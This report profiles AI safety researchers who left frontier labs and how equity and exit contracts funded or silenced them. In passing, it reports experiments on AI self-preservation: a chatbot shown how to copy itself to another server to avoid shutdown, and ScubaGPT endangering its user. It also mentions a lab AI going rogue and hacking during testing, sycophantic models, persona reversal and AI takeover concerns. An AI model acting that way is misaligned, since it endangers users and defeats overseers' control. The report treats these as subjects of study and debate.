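Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) criticised a similar, better-known experiment. Researchers told a chatbot to pursue a goal at all costs, then gave it a company email saying that the company was shutting it down because it no longer shared the goal. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy itself to another server. A model that follows such heavy hints may only be continuing the story. Adler's test is open to the same criticism because he wrote the deceptive option himself.

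The criticism is strong against the claim that ChatGPT has a survival instinct, though Adler's subtitle said only that such an instinct would be dangerous "if" AI has one. The criticism matters less to a diver, because software that endangers its user while acting out a story is unsafe whether or not it wants anything. The diver would need to know how often real products put a model in a position like ScubaGPT's, and only the companies that build and supply those products could say.

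### The 1,000 bills

Adler next investigated a claim about state AI legislation. In the first half of 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters of the ban repeatedly said that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills that year. Adler asked online whether anyone had broken the number down, then did it himself, using the bills and other people's analyses. He published the results on July 1 in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*.

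About 40% of the bills did not seem to be about AI. Of the rest, about 90% placed no specific requirements on AI developers, and some helped the industry. If the total is 1,000, about 600 bills are about AI and about 60 would require something specific of developers. About 80% of state bills never become law, so about 12 of the 60 would pass. Adler said he would be surprised if more than about 40 proposals a year mattered for frontier AI.

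Separate data support Adler's estimates. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a fact-check for the Consumer Federation of America, used a Vanderbilt University database that listed 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them, or 21%, close to the 20% that Adler's rule of thumb implies. A narrower tracker, covering only bills that apply to private companies in general, listed 56, of which six had passed. Its categories differ from Adler's, so the closeness of 56 to his estimate of 60 is partly luck.

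The Consumer Federation campaigns for regulation, but people on the other side of the debate had reached a similar figure. Winters and Weiland cite Dean Ball, Brundage's partner in the March 2025 dialogue, who thought only a few dozen of the bills amounted to substantive regulation. Ball later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House.

Even a few bills could be a heavy burden, because one large state can set rules that every national company has to follow. Adler's count does not settle whether they would be, but it makes the question easier to debate. He asked critics who believed the bills would contradict each other to identify the contradictions instead of citing the total number of bills.

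Adler's analysis came too late to affect the vote, because the Senate had dropped the ban, 99 to 1, in the early hours of the day he published it. A week later, Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, still used the number, describing more than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills" on their way through state capitals. But Winters and Weiland cited Adler that September in a paper they wrote for a House hearing, so his analysis had some use in the next round of debate. The question has also stayed current, since Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* that state legislators were introducing more AI bills than ever.

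### An essay in The New York Times

Adler reached a much larger audience in October 2025 with a guest essay in The New York Times. Sam Altman had announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT and would soon let verified adults use it for erotica. Adler doubted that the company had shown that it had mitigated those problems.

In the essay, Adler drew on his first job at OpenAI. In 2021 his team found that a customer's role-playing game, which used OpenAI's models to write stories, was producing a great deal of sexual material, some of it involving children. Players started many of these scenes, but the AI sometimes steered towards them too. OpenAI later prohibited erotic uses. Adler worried about users who were already emotionally attached to a chatbot, though he did not argue that erotica was wrong for adults. He asked OpenAI to report regularly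 on mental health problems among its users so the public could see whether things were improving.

OpenAI had already defended the policy before the essay appeared. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as saying the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and that erotica was only one example of giving adults more freedom. OpenAI also said ChatGPT would treat users as under 18 when it could not confirm their age. These answers addressed who could use the feature but gave no evidence that the mental health problems had eased. OpenAI came closer to providing that evidence the day before the essay ran, when it published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. Adler called this a good first step, but the figures did not include earlier months for comparison.

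The essay relied on inside knowledge that was four years old but had not become outdated the way knowledge of model capabilities does. Adler's account of the 2021 episode helped readers understand why OpenAI had originally banned erotica. Any outsider could have made his main request, for regular figures, though The New York Times might not have printed it from someone who had never run product safety at OpenAI.

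### Fellowships and money

Adler also took on roles without becoming an employee. MATS listed him as a mentor with the affiliation "Independent", and his research interests there included a common protocol for monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. He held a writing fellowship at the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes scientific and technological progress and runs intensive courses in building a blog and an audience. In July 2025 he published a piece arguing that AI safety and progress need not conflict.

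Adler's newsletter was small but growing. His two ChatGPT experiments got 38 and 33 likes, the most of the 12 posts he published between April and mid-August 2025. A piece from early 2026 on whether AI can exercise judgement got 66. The experiments also took the most work that others were unlikely to do.

Adler's readers did not pay for his newsletter. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists only free issues of *Clear-Eyed AI*. Writing fellowships seldom replace a technology salary, and neither his MATS profile nor his Roots of Progress Institute profile mentions a grant or shares. After four years at OpenAI, Adler may, like Brundage, have had vested equity to live on, but this is a guess.

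### Guidelight AI Standards

By mid-2026 Adler had co-founded Guidelight AI Standards. MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, a profile of one of its research staff, describes Guidelight's work on standards and assessments for safe frontier AI development. Kwon had previously worked on AI governance and modelling threats from AI.

This is close to what Brundage does at AVERI, and the two could complement each other. AVERI's auditing framework relies on standards that hardly exist yet in many areas, and Guidelight could help write them. As with Brundage, the idea goes back to the newsletter, where Adler argued in April 2025 that companies would not race to the top by themselves and that somebody had to "lift up the floor". A writer can recommend a minimum testing period in a newsletter, but it takes a staff to work out how long it should be, which tests it should include and how to tell whether a company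 has complied.

After the move, readers also need to know who Guidelight's co-founders and donors are, because it assesses AI companies. Kwon's profile names neither. AVERI, by comparison, published a list of its donors, which let outsiders see that one was an AI insurer.

Adler has kept writing for the public. One of his essays on the Roots of Progress site, *OpenAI’s rogue-hacking investigation leaves major questions unanswered*, criticises OpenAI's investigation into hacking by its own AI. Another member of OpenAI's safety staff left partly over the same subject.

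### David Robinson and nuclear safety

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His resignation essay appeared in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026.

Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He pointed to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blamed OpenAI's culture, in which he thought sprinting from launch to launch left too little room for care. He drew a comparison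 with nuclear plants, whose operators cannot wait for a meltdown to find out what was wrong with the reactor.

The case for iterative deployment is that some problems appear only in use. Adler, who does not defend OpenAI's current practices, told The Cognitive Revolution that releasing a system is valuable because developers learn from experience, although some systems may be too dangerous to release even for that purpose. The April 2025 update that made OpenAI's model flatter users fits his description. OpenAI's own checks missed the problem, the public noticed it within days, and the company withdrew the update. Robinson's argument is strongest where a company cannot undo the damage by withdrawing a system, for instance when an AI breaks into somebody else's computers.

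Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says that Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. Delaying launches alone would not have prevented that. A company would need to treat its own tests as hazardous. The nuclear comparison fits this problem better than his complaint about launches does, since a reactor is dangerous to its operators and neighbours before anyone buys its electricity.

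OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, but it neither accepted nor disputed Robinson's specific points. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but also gave readers an incident they could look up.

A week after the essay, Simon (2026) interviewed Robinson for NPR in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. It is too early to tell whether Robinson will become an independent researcher. Adler had only just announced his departure two months after leaving OpenAI.

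### Zoë Hitzig and advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, wrote a paper on personhood credentials with Adler and others in 2024. She spent two years at OpenAI, where she helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She left in February 2026, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained in a guest essay for The New York Times that she was leaving because of the harm a product might do to its users. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* grouped her with safety researchers who quit that week, though her work was closer to economics.

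Hitzig argued that advertising based on people's conversations with ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. People tell ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they think it has no motive of its own. She did not object to advertising in itself, and she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules. But she feared that the company would come to depend on the revenue and then weaken the rules, as she believed Facebook had done after promising its users control over their data.

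As an alternative, she suggested that businesses that profit from AI could subsidise free access for everyone else. If OpenAI did carry advertisements, she suggested that an independent body could have binding power over how it used personal data, or that users could place their data in a trust with a legal duty to act in their interests.

In January, OpenAI had said that it would label advertisements and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, that they would not influence those answers, and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. It also argued that advertising would let more people use ChatGPT without paying. All of this is consistent with Hitzig's argument, which was about whether the promises would last. Outsiders can check some of them, such as the labels, with an ordinary account, but they cannot see how OpenAI uses a conversation to choose an advertisement. The promise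 that worried her most is therefore one of the hardest for an independent researcher to test.

Less than a year has passed, so it is too soon to know whether OpenAI will keep to its rules, and Hitzig has had little time to develop her proposals into research. Unlike Adler, she held a junior fellowship at Harvard when she left, so she already had an institution where she could do that work.

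## Richard Ngo and others who left to do conceptual or technical research

Richard Ngo resigned from OpenAI in November 2024, three weeks after his boss, Brundage. He planned to do "mostly-independent" research, and in mid-2026 he still had no employer. Most of his work is on theory, especially what an intelligent agent is and how its goals form and change. He needs time for this, but almost no computing power. He writes less than Brundage or Adler about particular laws and products. Neel Nanda and Paul Christiano, who left labs earlier, also did research alone, though for much shorter periods.

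### Why Ngo left

Ngo had left a lab before, in 2020, when he was a research engineer at DeepMind. He decided to leave before he had another job, and spent a year at Cambridge on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant list *November 2020* (2020) lists a grant of up to $150,000 for the doctorate. He joined OpenAI in 2021. Ngo told the physicist Steve Hsu, on Hsu's podcast, that Sam Altman, who wanted a futurist, had contacted him on Facebook. Ngo met Altman regularly and had "a lot of intellectual freedom".

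So Ngo did not share Brundage's main complaint. In his farewell message to colleagues, which Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quotes, he said he had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world. He did not list the questions. During those months the board had fired Altman, who returned within days, and Leike and other safety staff had resigned.

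Data Center Dynamics quotes a broader reason from the same message. Ngo thought the "making AGI" part of OpenAI's mission to make AGI go well was on track, but he had gradually realised how hard it was to contribute to the "go well" part in a robustly positive way. He also wrote that he had not decided to leave for any single reason, had enjoyed his time there and was not immediately looking for other work.

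Leaving a lab does not remove that second difficulty, because labs can still use the ideas in an independent researcher's essays to build stronger models. Ngo later argued that something like this had happened to his whole field.

### Essays and stories

Ngo published *The Gentle Romance*, a collection of 22 science fiction stories, in December 2025. Many of them are about how law, the economy and personal relationships might work when some minds are far more capable than others. The stories also deal with whether a copy of a person, or a person who has become part of a larger AI, is still the same person. Ngo said on Hsu's podcast that his research has the same theme, and that nobody yet knows what an identity is in a technical sense.

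He also writes about the politics of AI safety, mostly as a critic of his own side. In a talk to effective altruists, he compared AI safety with environmentalism, which he blamed for worsening climate change by blocking nuclear power. He gave Hsu an example of how AI safety could backfire in a similar way. Campaigners who want an easily understood danger often talk about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and the obvious response is to keep AI in few hands. But if the real danger is an AI seizing power, concentrating power makes that easier. Preventing terrorism and preventing an AI takeover conflict less if governments restrict what models will do for users instead of who may build them.

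In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) wrote about the basic concepts that machine learning researchers and alignment theorists each use to think about AI. He regrets that he, funders and other groups pushed alignment researchers to adopt the concepts of machine learning. Later that year, in a series of posts called *What just happened?*, he argued that alignment researchers had played a major role in making AI more capable. As a result, he wrote, the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning.

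At DeepMind, Ngo worked with Leike on early reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers developed the method partly for alignment, but it later helped turn raw language models into products such as ChatGPT. Developers also use it to train models to refuse harmful requests, so whether it has done more good than harm is still debatable.

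*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to the series, objects that Ngo's alternatives required influence the field never had. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all promised to stop at some level of capability, a company outside the agreement could soon have overtaken them. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had matched OpenAI's o3 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The reply therefore defends trying to persuade the American government to take AGI much more seriously, a strategy that Ngo considers a mistake.

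### An agent made of agents

Ngo's main research claim is that every intelligent agent is, in an important sense, a group of agents. He starts with people. When he procrastinates instead of going to bed, part of him wants sleep and another part wants something else, so he does not seem to be following one settled ranking of what he wants. He calls these parts subagents and says that each has its own goals and its own picture of some part of the world, and that they form alliances with one another.

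He then extends the description to companies and countries, whose members also have different beliefs and goals but sometimes manage to act as one. If the same principles apply at every size (Ngo calls such principles scale-free), what people have learned about politics and organisations could help explain what happens inside an AI.

The usual mathematics of rational choice fits this picture poorly. It gives each agent a utility function, a number for how much the agent values each outcome, and assumes that the agent picks the action with the highest expected value. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what follows if a group and all its members behave this way, and if the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Apart from a constant, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

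U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Suppose that at midnight one subagent values another hour of reading at 3, another values an hour of sleep at 5, and both have equal weight. The weighted sum is higher for sleep. But if the first subagent falsely claims that reading is worth 10, the sum is higher for reading. Subagents can therefore get their way by exaggerating. The formula also assumes that neither subagent's goals will change during the argument.

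Ngo said on the podcast that game theory cannot capture "malleable utility functions" or the commitments that bind subagents together. His claim about commitments is too strong, since game theorists have studied promises and lies for decades. They have done much less work on goals that change through contact with other agents.

Ngo then predicts that groups whose interests partly align will often grow further apart once they start fighting, until each opposes things because the other side likes them. His example is Republicans and Democrats. He sees a possible parallel in language models, where training a model towards one set of values can make the opposite set easier to bring out. Researchers call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Ngo describes the personas a model can adopt as subagents that compete for control of what it does.

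Ngo called this a loose analogy that he hoped to make precise. A simpler explanation is that learning what honesty is also teaches a model what dishonesty is, so a small push may be enough to reverse its behaviour without any internal conflict. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to show that competition between personas makes the unwanted one stronger.

Ngo thinks researchers who study the inside of neural networks don't know what they are looking for, and that a good description of subagents would narrow the search. If he is right and finishes the theory, developers might be able to watch for the subagents that are active when a model lies.

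### How other researchers responded

Some researchers doubt that one theory can cover every scale. Natural selection may explain why ants cooperate, since evolution selects whole colonies together, but it does not explain how millions of people who have never met can build a country and launch a space programme. A theory general enough to explain both might predict little about either.

A commenter on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* was harsher about research on AI personas in general, calling it "unfalsifiable just so stories". The commenter was also cynical about ordinary safety work at labs but had come to think it did more good, because if very powerful AI arrives soon, it will resemble current models, and making those behave matters more than a deep theory. This objection is about timing as much as quality, and it applies to Ngo because he expects AI's abilities to keep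 growing gradually over ten or fifteen years.

The reply to *What just happened?* was more favourable to this part of his work. Its author could not think of a better explanation of how values form than Ngo's, but thought Ngo underrated the difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. Without that difference, it is hard to describe a spy who serves one government for years while wanting only to help another.

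Institutions have treated Ngo as a serious researcher. MATS lists him as a mentor in agent foundations, the theoretical study of intelligent agents. In 2026, a well-funded nonprofit offered him a job.

### Working without an institution

When Hsu asked whether independence was a temporary phase, Ngo answered "ideally indefinitely". He thinks research institutions constrain people even when the pressure is subtle. Tenured professors can study whatever they like, yet most continue the work that earned them tenure. Ngo said many researchers know more than he does about machine learning theory or economics, but he hopes his advantage is that he can "think the unpublishable thoughts for long enough" to reach publishable ones.

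He believes academic papers are especially bad for research like his, because they require a clean formal definition before anyone understands the concept. But a formal definition also lets other people test an idea and find mistakes that could go unnoticed for years if it stayed vague.

Ngo can afford this because of his old job. In *My 2025 donations (so far)*, Ngo (2025) wrote that he had cashed out some of his OpenAI equity for the first time and given away $360,000 of his own money that year, more than ten times as much as in any earlier year. He also directed $100,000 from Manifund, a charitable funding platform. He did not disclose his wealth, but he presumably has at least a few million dollars in assets, since he advised readers with less than that not to donate.

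Several of the gifts went to other people with unusual research programmes, including $50,000 to Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies how language models behave, and $100,000 to the researcher Sahil. He then decided that the best way to bet on his own research taste was to hire research assistants, which he expected to take most of his "donation" budget for the next year. He could perhaps have raised the money elsewhere but preferred, at least at first, not to be "beholden to any external funders". He would like more people who became wealthy at labs to do the same.

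Few independent researchers have this much freedom. It also means that they don't have to convince anyone before starting a project, and a sceptical funder sometimes notices a problem that a researcher and his friends have missed.

### The job he almost took

Despite his preference for independence, Ngo accepted a position in 2026 at Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research. He wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he was to be a staff research scientist in agent foundations. After signing, he told Resolution about a politics curriculum he had created, whose topics included racial differences in IQ, the feminisation of academia and anti-white racism. He suggested running it again before he started, so that nobody would mistake it for Resolution's work. Resolution then withdrew the offer.

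According to Ngo, Geoffrey Irving, one of the people he dealt with there, was more worried about Ngo's posts on X. Irving wanted to hire academics who were new to alignment and feared the posts would put them off. He told Ngo he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing posts.

Ngo thinks Resolution was wrong, both ethically and in terms of its own goals. He believes the same principles govern minds and societies, so he considers evidence from politics relevant to technical alignment. One reader thought Resolution was right to worry about how employees and partners would react to Ngo. Another, who was sometimes put off by Ngo's politics, replied that an organisation doing original work needs people whose thoughts go in uncomfortable directions.

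The dispute shows a risk of independent research that money only partly offsets. Ngo had no employer who could stop him from publishing, but what he published could affect whether a future employer hired him. He noted that such decisions are harder on researchers who are younger and "less independently wealthy".

### Neel Nanda and the network that learned to add

Neel Nanda's independent period was shorter than Ngo's and produced a result that others could check. In 2022 he left Anthropic, where he had worked on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. He then studied grokking, a phenomenon OpenAI researchers had found in which a small network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly starts getting them right.

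Nanda trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 113 hours on the clock, 100 + 20 makes 7. He trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it soon memorized their sums. After thousands more passes through the data, its errors on the other pairs dropped sharply.

Nanda then worked out what the network had learned. It turned each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles, and going past 113 meant going all the way round. For a number a, the network represented sin(wa) and cos(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns. It combined the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry, such as:

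cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network gave each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With a single value of w, several wrong answers score almost as well, so the network added up the scores from a few values of w, which gave the correct answer a clearly higher total than the others.

Nanda and four co-authors published the full analysis in 2023 as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They found that the network gradually developed the trigonometric method while it still relied on memorised answers, and that its errors on new pairs fell steeply as training removed those answers. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might also develop inside a model before any behavioural test reveals it.

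The work needed little computing power because the network had only about 200,000 parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. Nanda could train it on one graphics card, and anyone can produce the data with a calculator. He also needed nothing confidential, so access to Anthropic's models would have helped little.

The small scale also limits the result. The team could measure the hidden progress only after they knew which algorithm to look for, and nobody knows that in advance for a large language model. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that modest changes to such a network can lead it to add by a different method. If networks can learn addition in several ways, fully understanding one may not help much with understanding another.

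Nanda joined Google DeepMind within about a year of leaving Anthropic and came to lead its mechanistic interpretability team. He had shown that one person could explain a tiny network completely, but the models people worry about were inside companies. In December 2025 his team announced that it was moving away from seeking complete explanations and towards working on safety problems where partial understanding already helps.

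### Paul Christiano's three months

Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, left at the end of January 2021. By late April he had founded the Alignment Research Center, so he was independent for about three months.

His March essay *My research methodology* describes how he works. He proposes a way of training an AI, then tries to imagine a plausible story in which the trained AI turns against people. If he finds one, he changes the method or drops it and starts again. He doesn't have to train anything, and one convincing story is enough to reject a proposal that might have taken a lab months to test.

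The method can reject training methods that would work well in practice, because it assumes the worst, and it can approve a bad one if nobody imagines how it would fail. Colleagues can help with the second problem by thinking of failures the theorist missed, which is a good reason to want them even if he needs no equipment. Ngo says he spent a few years looking for flaws in Christiano's views.

### Mrinank Sharma after Anthropic

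Sharma had research experience that could have supported an independent career, though the press described him as leaving Anthropic for poetry. *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry* (Agarwal, 2026) lists his work on why AI models flatter their users and on safeguards against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He left on February 9, 2026, according to The Hans India's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Mrinank Sharma Quits, Chooses Poetry Over Tech*.

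Mrinank Sharma's plans did not include AI research. Eastern Eye reported that he wanted to devote himself to "courageous speech". The Federal's *Who is Mrinank Sharma?* adds that he hoped to do more facilitation and community-building, return to Britain and step back from public view for a time. He does not appear to have published AI research since, but because he wanted privacy, this is weak evidence of what he has been doing.

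Three other people left Anthropic at about the same time, according to VKTR's *A World in Peril*. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, became head of preparedness at OpenAI. Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, who were not in safety roles, left to "start something new". None of the four announced a period of independent safety research.

Sharma would have had to give up much of his old research even if he had wanted to continue it. Shortly before he resigned, he and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, which examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so a researcher with a few hundred volunteered conversations could easily find none.

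### Which research needs a lab?

The resources an independent researcher needs depend mainly on what they want to study. Theory requires little beyond the researcher's time. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, an independent theorist who set his own agenda expected to make about $90,000 that year, which is cheap for a research programme. Work on small networks also requires a graphics card or a few hours of rented computing. Adler tested ChatGPT's behaviour with ordinary access. Researchers can also examine open-weight models, whose developers publish all the numbers inside them, although the strongest models remain closed.

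Research that depends on a lab's private data, unreleased models or training methods is hard to do outside the lab. The reply to Ngo's *What just happened?* cites the testing organisation METR, which failed to complete an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that ruling out catastrophic risk would require access to the model's internals or its training run. Putting a safeguard into a product, as Sharma did, also requires the company's cooperation.

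Some people need a lab because of their skills. Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking the defences of machine learning systems, left DeepMind in 2025 because he felt it was getting in the way of his research, and then joined Anthropic. He explained in *Career Update* that he is better at building things well than at advising others how to build them, which suited a frontier lab. He could also leave Anthropic after two months if it went badly, whereas he would have felt obliged to give a nonprofit or a university two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time.

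Theorists may not want to work alone either. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a group of five experienced researchers who will try to create new theory for understanding minds, which is close to what Ngo does by himself. Resolution aims to turn "human creativity and compute into alignment progress" and expects to need more of both, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Part of its plan is to automate alignment research, so even theory may come to depend on large computing budgets.

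As of 2026, AI research assistants have made independent work easier. An AI agent can write and run the code for an experiment like Nanda's, search the literature and check a proof, which once took collaborators or months of practice. This helps most with careful implementation, the kind of work that kept Carlini in a lab. Outsiders still can't get Claude's conversation records or a closed model's internals this way. Labs can also use the same assistants, and stronger unreleased ones, with far more computing power, so independent researchers can do more than before and still fall further behind on questions where scale helps.

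Ngo sees another risk in this, because an AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable. He wrote to Resolution about this risk while it was considering him for the job. The hardest part of his own work is making vague concepts precise, and there it is difficult to tell whether an AI assistant has helped or only produced something that sounds right. In November 2025 he had the money to pay for either AI assistance or staff, and he planned to hire people.

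## What equity and exit contracts allowed

Ngo could plan to hire assistants because he had sold OpenAI equity for cash. Brundage and Adler may have lived on theirs too. Equity is less dependable than savings, because shareholders in a private company can't sell whenever they need money, and until May 2024 former OpenAI staff risked losing their equity if they criticised the company.

### From a share award to a rent payment

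Labs award employees equity in several forms. Stock options give the right to buy shares later at a price set when the options are granted. Restricted stock units are promises to deliver shares once the employee has met certain conditions. For years OpenAI used profit participation units, which were contractual claims on future profits that carried no ownership of the company. It moved to conventional stock when it restructured in October 2025.

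The award then vests, usually in instalments over about four years. Many companies make new staff wait for the first instalment, which is why Coxon left Anthropic after four months with none of the award. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its six-month wait, so a recruit who quit there after four months would now keep part of the award.

Employees who leave with stock options often have only about 90 days to exercise them. To do so, they have to pay for the shares and sometimes pay tax on a gain they have not yet realized. The company may also give them exit papers to sign.

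The sale is the step they control least. Private companies generally restrict who may buy their shares, so most holders wait for a tender offer, in which the company buys shares from staff at a set price or arranges for investors to do so. In 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), Javier Avalos, who runs the market-data firm Caplight, says that OpenAI's staff had held fully vested shares for some time, and that a company at this stage faces pressure to let people sell. Some holders also arrange private sales. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, holders can sell to anyone, but usually only after a lock-up period.

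Tax takes a large share of the proceeds. Omar, an invented alignment researcher, leaves his lab with $600,000 of vested equity and sells all of it. He pays 35% in tax, or $210,000, and keeps $390,000. He spends $130,000 a year, so his runway is three years:

600,000 × (1 − 0.35) ÷ 130,000 = 3

The 35% tax rate is a round figure. A Californian whose whole payout counted as wages could pay a little over 40%, which would shorten Omar's runway by about three months. The share price and the right to sell matter more than the tax rate.

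| What happens to Omar's shares | Cash after tax | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| He sells at once for $600,000 | $390,000 | 3 years |
| The price rises 50% before he can sell | $585,000 | 4.5 years |
| The price falls 40% before he can sell | $234,000 | 1.8 years |
| The company never lets him sell | $0 | None |

A delay can end his independence even if the price holds. Suppose Omar also has $65,000 in the bank, enough for six months, and the next tender offer is a year away. Counting his equity, he has enough for three and a half years, but he has nothing to live on in months seven to twelve. He could borrow, find a grant or do contract work, or he could take a job and give up his independence. A late sale hurts leavers most, because their former colleagues can wait for it on full salaries.

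### Vested equity in exchange for silence

OpenAI's old exit papers contained a non-disparagement agreement that barred former staff from criticising the company for life. Even telling somebody that the agreement existed was a breach. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but companies rarely threaten equity that people have already earned.

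Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance division in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit contract. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, and he wanted to stay free to criticise it. He wrote online that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. In June he told The New York Times that it was worth about $1.7 million. With Omar's tax rate and spending, that sum would pay for eight and a half years of independent work.

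Even after his refusal, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. He could say that he thought the company was reckless, but he could not publish its secrets as evidence.

Other people signed an agreement, including Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI in 2023 and wrote in May 2024 that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. By then outsiders had begun to suspect that such agreements existed, because former staff kept going quiet when asked whether they had signed one, and anyone not bound by one could have said no.

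Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on May 17, 2024. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign, and that he had not known about the threat. A few days later Piper published company documents that Altman had signed in April 2023. They gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity, including the power to stop them from selling it.

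Chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so Altman's signature does not show that he lied. But his first point is weaker than it sounds. The threat had already worked on people who signed and kept quiet, so OpenAI had no reason to cancel their equity. OpenAI staff had also told departing employees that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

OpenAI then apologised, dropped the clause from its standard papers and said it would never take away vested equity. It also released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them. It did not say how many agreements were mutual. Under the new policy Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he could not have known he would when he refused.

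It is unclear whether a court would have enforced the old terms. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, decided that an employer may not offer ordinary staff a severance agreement that makes them give up the right to criticise the employer or discuss the agreement. The decision does not protect managers, and many senior researchers manage people. Anyone who challenged the terms would also have had to pay lawyers and wait, perhaps for years, with most of their wealth at stake, so the threat probably worked on most people whether or not it was lawful.

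In July 2024 whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards the law offers whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policy protects employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Some outside readers thought the company had merely copied a standard technology contract that lacked the exceptions the SEC expects. Copying is a plausible explanation for a missing exception, but a less plausible one for a clause that cost people their vested equity.

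The dispute limits what anyone can infer from what former OpenAI staff said before late May 2024. Someone who left quietly may have been content or may have been protecting a million dollars in equity, and outsiders can't tell which. Brundage, Ngo and Adler all left months after OpenAI dropped the clause. If they held back, they had other reasons, such as friendship, confidentiality or the hope of working with the company again.

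### Who may join a tender offer?

OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity left open who could sell it. At that time, former staff could turn their profit participation units into cash only in tender offers that OpenAI ran. Anyone the company excluded from every offer would still have equity but could not use it to cover living expenses.

CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had let current staff sell up to $10 million in at least one tender offer, while former staff could sell no more than $2 million. OpenAI then said it would give both groups the same limit. Either limit would have been enough for someone in Omar's position. The report mattered more because it showed that OpenAI set the limits at its own discretion and could as easily have barred former staff from selling at all.

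In July five US senators asked OpenAI to commit to removing any other terms that it could use to penalise staff who raised concerns in public, such as the power to exclude people from tender offers. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not, which was true but did not address their request. It had little reason to exclude its critics, because the press would have noticed, and it could easily have reassured them by promising not to.

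OpenAI's record has improved since the dispute, and it has let former staff sell shares on a large scale. Its staff sold $1.5 billion of equity in a 2024 tender offer and $6.6 billion in October 2025, when the company was worth $500 billion. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界. 李's *IPO前再套现* also describes the sale as open to former staff. But OpenAI can still set new terms for each sale, and a person planning two years of unpaid research has to guess when the next one will be.

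The timing of a sale also affects the price. OpenAI's valuation rose 70% between the last two tender offers. Each share gained less, because part of the increase was new money from investors who received new shares, but people who waited to sell still did well. Ngo's first sale came up to a year after he left, so he must have lived on other money until then, possibly savings from his OpenAI salary.

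If OpenAI went public, it would no longer control the decision. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to 李, but has announced no date. Сарычева reported in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд* that it might wait until 2027.

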